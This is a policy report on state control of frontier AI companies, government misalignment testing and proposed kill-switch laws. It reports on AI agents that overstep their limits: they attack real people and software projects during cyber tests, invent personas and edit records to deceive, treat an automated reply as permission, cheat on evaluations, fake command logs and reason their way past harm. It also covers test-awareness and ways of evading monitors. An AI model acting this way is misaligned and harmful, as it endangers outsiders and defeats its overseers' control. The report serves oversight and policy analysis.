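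### Public shareholdings

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies. How much control a stake gives depends on its terms. In 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board, whereas its single "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

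On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and called such a partnership "a beautiful thing". Altman had been privately suggesting a public stake to officials. Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further three days earlier, proposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions and pay dividends to citizens. Sacks warned that nationalisation would bring companies and government still closer together and could end in a Chinese-style "social credit system".

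Neither idea appears to have given the government a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. One obstacle is that shares in these companies are expensive. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, so a tenth of it would cost nearly $200 billion, more than a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak. The government would be more likely to ask for shares in exchange for something, as it did when it converted Intel's subsidies into stock.

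The government could use seats on company boards to demand answers about misaligned agents. But it would also profit when a company grew quickly, which would give it a reason to overlook problems that might delay a product. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest even without owning shares in the reactors it licensed.

### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, a president can require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and collect information from industry.

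These powers suit a government that wants more of a product, as with Covid vaccines in 2020. It is less clear whether Hegseth could have used them to make Anthropic drop its limits. He could have argued that he was ordering an existing product. Anthropic could have replied that Claude without its limits was a different product, especially if the company had to retrain the model. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead.

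The Cairo Review notes that Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report safety tests relied on the Act. The duty applied to developers training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. The order is the only use of the Act to date with loss of control among its stated concerns. It let officials learn about a dangerous result but gave them no power to stop a release, and Trump cancelled the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

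### China's means

The Chinese government can put more pressure on its companies than the American government can, and it starts earlier in a product's life. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the model. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The American review has no publicly known pass marks. But the Chinese test is mostly about forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still disable its own shutdown command, as DeepSeek's did in Fangcun AI's tests.

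The Chinese Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work, and company law requires firms to support these organisations' activities. They give the Party a channel to managers. Their influence varies, though, and few are likely to have the expertise to inspect a training run.

State investors sometimes get influence with very small shareholdings. In 2021, one bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. DeepSeek is now also partly state-owned.

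Chinese authorities also restrict travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. According to The Information, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits protect Chinese know-how but also make it harder for researchers to discuss misalignment with colleagues abroad.

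The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has little need to seize companies because it can already steer them through data rules, procurement and access to computing power. That seems right, so formal ownership is a poor measure of state control.

### Access to AI or protection from it

| Measure | Gaining access to capability | Preventing misuse | Reducing misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
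| Biden's reporting duty, 2023–25 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Pentagon's action against Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | No | Yes | No |
| Review under the June 2026 order | Yes | Yes | Not visibly |
| White House Accord | No | Partly | Yes, by voluntary promises |
| FTC investigation | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Chinese registration of models | No | Yes | Very little |

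The review gives the government information and early access to models, up to a month before other partners. An agency that gets a new hacking model that early has an obvious interest in how it could help American spies. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was already using Mythos in June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The Accord deals most directly with misalignment, but the companies enforce it themselves, whereas the FTC has legal powers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC's investigation of leading AI companies to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices that hurt consumers, so it may struggle to address cases in which an AI agent attacks another company's computers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies against using safety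 fears to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

The administration may have used compulsion to address access and misuse partly because the laws for doing so already existed. Procurement and export laws give it strong powers, whereas no federal statute requires developers to keep their own agents under control. A power to shut down a dangerous model would probably also need new legislation, but the administration has resisted sweeping AI legislation.

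### From soft nationalisation to a single project

Taking ownership of the companies would be much harder for the US government. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government would also have to pay fair compensation, and Anthropic alone is worth about 6% of a year's US output.

The Cairo Review predicts that soft nationalisation will continue in three stages. Officials would first demand information, then require their permission for some training runs and releases, and finally bring the companies into classified military work. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese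 breakthrough.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture, rather than be confiscated, and several hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought it was unrealistic to expect the government to leave superintelligence to a start-up.

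In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the work a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. This would have given AI companies the same priority for supplies as the Apollo programme had. The recommendation included no condition for making AGI controllable.

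A third plan would share the project with allies. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, suggested in 2025 that governments could learn from Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964. Comsat, a private company chartered by Congress, represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the consortium's satellites, while member countries shared the costs and votes. The United States began with a majority of the votes, so it kept control while giving allies a reason not to build a rival system. An AI version could give other democracies some say over a technology they can't build alone, though an American majority could still outvote them.

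Some of these plans include safety features. Aschenbrenner proposed running the most powerful systems on computers without outside connections, monitoring what they did, removing dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons, and avoiding risky training methods. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went further. It proposed that member states ban advanced AI development everywhere except at one secure, safety-focused institution, so that it would not have to race competitors.

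These safeguards could help, but calling a system "isolated" does not make it so. OpenAI's July test, for example, was supposed to be isolated. A physical gap between machines is much harder to cross, though someone still has to carry results out and updates in.

### Whether one project would be safer

A company cannot easily defend its models against a foreign intelligence service, and a state project could provide military guards, vetted staff and classified networks. The Manhattan Project had similar protections, and Soviet spies still got into Los Alamos. A single site with the best model would also be the obvious target. The government could instead share intelligence with several companies and pay for stronger security, without merging them into one project.

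A merger could also end the race between American companies and leave more time for testing. A lead over China would allow the project to be cautious, but the people in charge could still choose not to be. The atomic bomb scientists carried on after they knew that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and in its plan, the commission told AI developers to race from the beginning.

China might respond to a US national AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a state might sabotage a rival's attempt to gain overwhelming power through AI. An enormous national data centre would be hard to hide. The danger is greater if Washington announces a race for AGI, because Beijing could then justify a project of its own.

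Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger could remove the checks seen in the Anthropic dispute, where the company was able to refuse the Pentagon and judges heard its case. Officials could give the managers of a government project orders, possibly secret ones, and could use the most capable AI against political opponents with few people in a position to object.

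A single classified project would also weaken outside checks on misalignment. METR and Redwood Research were able to examine records of the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI restricted what they looked at. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins by its models that it had missed. In a single classified project, officials could keep the first incident secret, and there would be no other company to search its own records in response.

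The case for a single project is therefore weak as long as the government can protect and inspect several companies separately. It would be stronger if the companies could not stop foreign spies from stealing their models, or if the main powers agreed to stop racing and needed one place to continue the work under joint supervision.

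## How governments test for misalignment, and what they have found

To find out whether a model is misaligned, a government needs someone outside the company to get access to the model, choose tests that could expose the problem and report the results to an official with authority to act on them. Britain's AISI has published some of the best public evidence of AI agents deceiving people and attacking outsiders to finish a task, but British law gives nobody the power to block a model's release because of such evidence.

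### Five testing bodies compared

| | Loss of control in its remit | Staff | Budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year until 2030 | By agreement with developers |
| US CAISI | Not by name | Unclear | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, for its predecessor | By agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | Yes, through the Code of Practice | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | €46.5 million to set it up | Can demand it by law |
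| South Korea's institute | Yes | About 30 planned at its launch | Unclear | Mostly by agreement |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No formal testing mandate | Drawn from member institutions | Unclear | No known power to demand it |

The figures are only roughly comparable. The AI Office, for example, enforces the whole of the EU's AI law, so most of its staff work on other things. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help with testing models, including for loss of control.

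AISI advertises funding of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1 billion worth of public computing. DSIT, its parent ministry, plans a slightly smaller budget of £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030. Inflation will reduce what that budget can buy each year, and AISI has found that testing what recent models can do takes a lot of computing.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes valuable work on misuse rather than misalignment. It covers tests in these areas and an attempt to hijack ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them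 with a trick aimed at the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI has since widened its focus slightly. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents and listed models that pursue misaligned objectives among the risks. But that summer, when CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, they tested its hacking skills. CAISI now treats misalignment as one security problem among several, and there is no public sign that loss of control has become a main part of its remit.

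China's Association has a mostly representative and advisory role. Other bodies do the testing, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose standard tests now cover loss of control.

### Testing by invitation

AISI gets access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. These agreements have worked better than one might expect. Developers trust AISI enough to let it switch off the filters that block hacking requests, so it can measure what a model can do without them. AISI has also published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic without losing their cooperation.

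But the company still decides which models to give government testers, and when. One of the two models behind the break-in at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and government testers may never get to examine a model like that.

Another problem is that worrying behaviour can appear after a test has ended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use new models more widely as agents. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's use inside the company. The think tank concludes that developers should release models in stages and keep monitoring them, because they can't rely mainly on tests before release. To check this kind of monitoring, governments would need access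 to a company's daily work, which is much more than they need to test a model. AISI has begun by trying to get past the monitors that some developers use to watch their own agents.

### The August report on 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks.

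In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

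| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in about a fifth of its runs, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. All the runs involved the same kind of task, and most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent.

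AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. OpenAI also points out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. Both mistakes probably contributed, but neither fully explains the misbehaviour. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and people don't normally need to be told not to deceive strangers. AISI had assumed that, after alignment training, AI models wouldn't need to be told either.

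The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Although AISI specialises in dangerous AI, nobody there had been watching the agents as they worked. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring.

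The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators had suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of making their earlier disclosures as a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI is harder to suspect of this, because it sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes to publish these results.

### The September tests of GPT‑6 Astra

AISI then built a test based on what had gone wrong. It gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking tasks in a fully simulated environment, including a simulated internet, and recorded whether they attacked open-source software outside the task (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). AISI tested GPT‑6 Astra before its public release, again with the model's hacking filters off.

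In AISI's tests, GPT‑5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack and GPT‑5.6 Sol rarely did, in 6.3% of its attempts, but the newest model, GPT‑6 Astra, succeeded in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, so vague instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

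Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission makes an agent easier to supervise only if the agent waits for a person to answer.

OpenAI reports almost the opposite trend. In its own tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results could be correct, because the model may have become more careful with a customer's files, in line with OpenAI's results, but less careful during hard hacking tasks, in line with AISI's. A government that saw only one set of tests would get a misleading picture of whether alignment was improving.

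An earlier AISI study also shows how much the findings depend on the choice of test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This was worth checking because developers increasingly use AI for such research, but the April result did not predict what happened in July. AISI has also found models cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers who looked only at the final score could mistake cheating for skill and miss a sign of misalignment.

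In the September tests, AISI had the advantage of already knowing what to look for. It says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

### When a model recognises a test

Models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI published an experiment in which it confined an open-source agent called OpenClaw to an isolated part of its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

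This could distort results in either direction. A model might behave better because it detects signs that someone may be watching, which would hide a danger, or worse because it treats its victims as imaginary, which would exaggerate the danger. AISI thinks the second effect may have caused some of Astra's attacks.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this problem by recreating the July evaluation as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The Indian Express reports that they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people.

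Mythos 5 often justified an attack by claiming that the people involved were simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support the claim. AISI found no cases of the model wrongly arguing that simulated people were real, a mistake it should sometimes have made if it were simply confused. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning because the model's arguments consistently favoured continuing the task.

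The people in the recreated test were simulated, so the model's conclusion was right even though its reasons were bad. But Mythos 5 had reasoned in the same way in July, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model says it believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that can persuade itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

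Anthropic investigated the incident separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It replayed the original run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Each replay started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not an overall rate. Still, the large gap suggests that developers can train agents to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

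Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged this behaviour immediately. But AISI (2026) argues that the failures matter outside testing, because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks.

### Who acts on a result

British ministers have good access to AISI's findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the prime minister received its latest results before the public did.

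Those results came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 could break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister then said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI.

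Zero Energy measured hacking ability, however, and the model did what AISI had asked of it. The test therefore showed how much harm a misaligned agent could do, but not how likely one is to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to review their defences. This advice was useful, but it put the burden on possible victims and none on the developer.

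OpenAI had released GPT‑6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published these results, and GPT‑6 Astra was also already public when AISI reported on that model's supply-chain attacks. The safeguards on the public versions may have justified releasing both models, but OpenAI made that judgement itself and did not need any British regulator to agree.

AISI generally does not say what the government should do. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's first trends report, in December 2025, was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Neutrality probably helps AISI keep the companies' trust. The lack of recommendations would matter less if a regulator could act on the findings, but at present a bad result goes to the developer, which may fix the problem, and to ministers, who can object.

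The United States has a different gap, in that a bad result on an alignment test would not by itself make a model subject to review under the June order.

### What counts as evidence of loss of control

Researchers disagree about how worrying these findings are, partly because they look for different kinds of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology looks at whether warning signs have appeared at all. In February 2026 it listed seven, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and found examples of each in experiments, academic research or products in use. It argues that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority.

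In their October 2026 paper, Uuk and colleagues assessed how much each experiment proves. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

They found the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Self-replication was only "speculative", because the two available studies had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could have reversed that rating.

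Counting warning signs can show that a behaviour is possible, but only the stricter method tests how sound each experiment was. Its findings become outdated as new models appear, and its rating for situational awareness already looks doubtful after OpenClaw identified AISI by name.

The July runs at AISI supply much of what the older studies lacked, because the agents tried to deceive real people on the real internet. It is less clear whether the agents understood what they were doing, and AISI called the evidence mixed in August. The October investigation reduced that doubt but did not remove it. Together, the runs and the investigation are much stronger evidence that current agents will deceive people to complete a task than anything Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

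These findings provide far less evidence about permanent loss of control. Uuk and colleagues are concerned with AI that seeks power and resists correction, but AISI's agents did not try to escape their confinement or attack AISI's own systems, and they stopped when staff shut them down.

Sceptics can also point to how rare serious cases seem to be. Anthropic searched records of its models' work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million records that the search flagged. Anthropic found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the others, and the search did not cover AISI's tests.

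Tests may never provide better evidence on the worst dangers, because no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could spread beyond anyone's control. Uuk and colleagues accept this, and say that weak evidence is no excuse for doing nothing. They advise against funding testing at the expense of work on dangers with better evidence. That is reasonable for a regulator with a fixed budget, but today's budgets are so small that a government could spend far more on testing without taking much from anything else.

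### What governments spend on misalignment

Britain funds alignment research as well as testing. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had total funding of £27 million, some of it from partners. In 2024 ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of research into mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave.

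Clearly identifiable spending by the United States is smaller. In 2023 its National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme for research on safe AI systems, partly funded by a private foundation. Comparable figures for China are not available.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's whole budget | £240 million | 2026 to 2030 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 |
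| Alignment Project | £27 million, with partners | Announced by February 2026 |
| UK government's AI plan | £2 billion | 2025 spending review |
| UK Research and Innovation's AI funding | £1.6 billion | 2026 to 2030 |

AISI's budget is equal to 15% of what UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend on AI over the same four years. Rangarajan of the think tank Policy Connect reports that the spending review gave the AI plan £2 billion. AISI's budget is equal to 12% of that sum, which may include AISI's own money. Both percentages overstate the effort on misalignment, because AISI also studies hacking, biological weapons, persuasion and fraud.

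In the United States, the $10 million for CAISI's predecessor would be about 0.2% of what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

The gap with private companies is even wider. AISI's £60 million a year (about $79 million) is less than half of what OpenAI alone says it is spending, on an annualised basis, to search its records for misaligned conduct. It is about 0.01% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026.

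## Laws and emergency powers against loss of control

Evidence that a model is misaligned is more useful if the law specifies what must happen next. Legislators can require developers to take precautions, require them to report incidents, or give officials the power to stop a system. So far they have mostly required precautions and reporting. The main AI laws give officials no quick way to stop a misaligned agent that a developer is running on its own computers.

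### Laws already passed

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Under the AI Act, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission only gained the power to fine developers for neglecting them in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will enforce them.

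Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice agree to assess loss of control specifically. They also accept deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make it work). Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market.

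California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also consider the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These rules on internal use are useful because the agents of 2026 caused trouble while their developers were running them internally.

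SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can count without any injury if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. There is no report that the break-ins of 2026 injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack on Hugging Face.

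New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar thresholds and a shorter deadline of 72 hours. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's rewrite removed that rule. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| | Training threshold | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty | Start |
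|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

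The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, and by its own account OpenAI spends that much in two days on searching its own records for misaligned conduct. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. The most prominent enforcement action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents, which the state filed only in November.

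The state laws may not last. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the administration kept trying to block such laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, and notes that none of them is a statute. Only Congress can clearly override the states, so most arguments about a federal AI law are also about what would happen to California's.

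### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers all three stages and gives the most detail on how to stop a system. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would build and operate the controls itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would tell it when to use them.

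The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the technology to others.

The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event would qualify if they occurred outside structured testing:

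- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate measures, from suspending some users to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and inspectors could check that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer for five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go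 to court. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, for defying an order.

Because the bill says "occurred", officials could not issue an order just because they expected an incident, however good their evidence. The bill does ask the department to consider requiring companies to be able to respond gradually to a "credible risk", for example by slowing a model down, but that provision only covers what companies must be able to do.

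### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company in July 2026, since its older models had earned far more than $500 million the year before. It is less clear whether its duties would have covered the two models that carried out the attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol had reached its first customers only in late June, and OpenAI never planned to release the other. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model.

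The agents' conduct fits two of the four descriptions. They pursued an unintended goal when they attacked another company to learn how the scorer worked. Some also practised faking the record of their commands, which looks like concealment from monitoring. Nobody died, and no damage close to $100 million is known.

But the attack began in a structured test, ExploitGym, and OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did, from the first cheating to the break-in, happened during that test and is therefore excluded. The department could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The bill describes red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in "a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. I think the department's argument better fits the law's purpose, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing fines would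 contest that argument.

California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by excluding deception only if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking instead. Lieu and Moran could narrow their exclusion in the same way, so that it covers contained tests but not agents that escape from them.

If the bill had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 3 August, because an alert exposed the agents on 19 July. OpenAI would have met that deadline easily, since it went public on 21 July. A shutdown order would have come too late to help, because the break-in ended on 13 July and OpenAI stopped the runs itself before the government could have known about them. The main benefit would have been an independent check of OpenAI's records and of its claim to have contained the problem.

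The bill probably would not have required a report on the message-board activity that a team inside OpenAI noticed in late May, because the activity took place inside a test and the people who saw it did not recognise its importance. If noticing it had counted as awareness of a covered incident, a report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the attack, and the bill might have made more difference.

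The Medicare breach makes a stronger case for a deadline. OpenAI recorded that intrusion by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the bill exempts such reports from freedom-of-information laws, so Australia would still have depended on somebody choosing to tell it.

### The other federal bills

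The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, puts more weight on precautions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

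Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could therefore act on expected harm, whereas under the Kill Switch Act they would have to wait for an incident. But PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the same high threshold as California's, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that, and an agent that only refused to shut down might too.

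A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI, including for loss of control. Developers could not release a system covered by the bill without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

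Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. WLRN reports that a summary of their plan defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. This definition would be hard to apply in court because current models already outperform people at many mental tasks and fail at others. A judge would need to know which tasks count, how many, and which people to compare the models with.

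| | Before an incident | After an incident | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the means to shut down | Report within 15 days | Homeland security secretary, once an incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks and audits | Report serious incidents | Commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal evaluation | Share information with the programme | No release without taking part |
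| Sanders-Casar bill | Pause until rules exist | Not its focus | Permanent ban on superintelligence |

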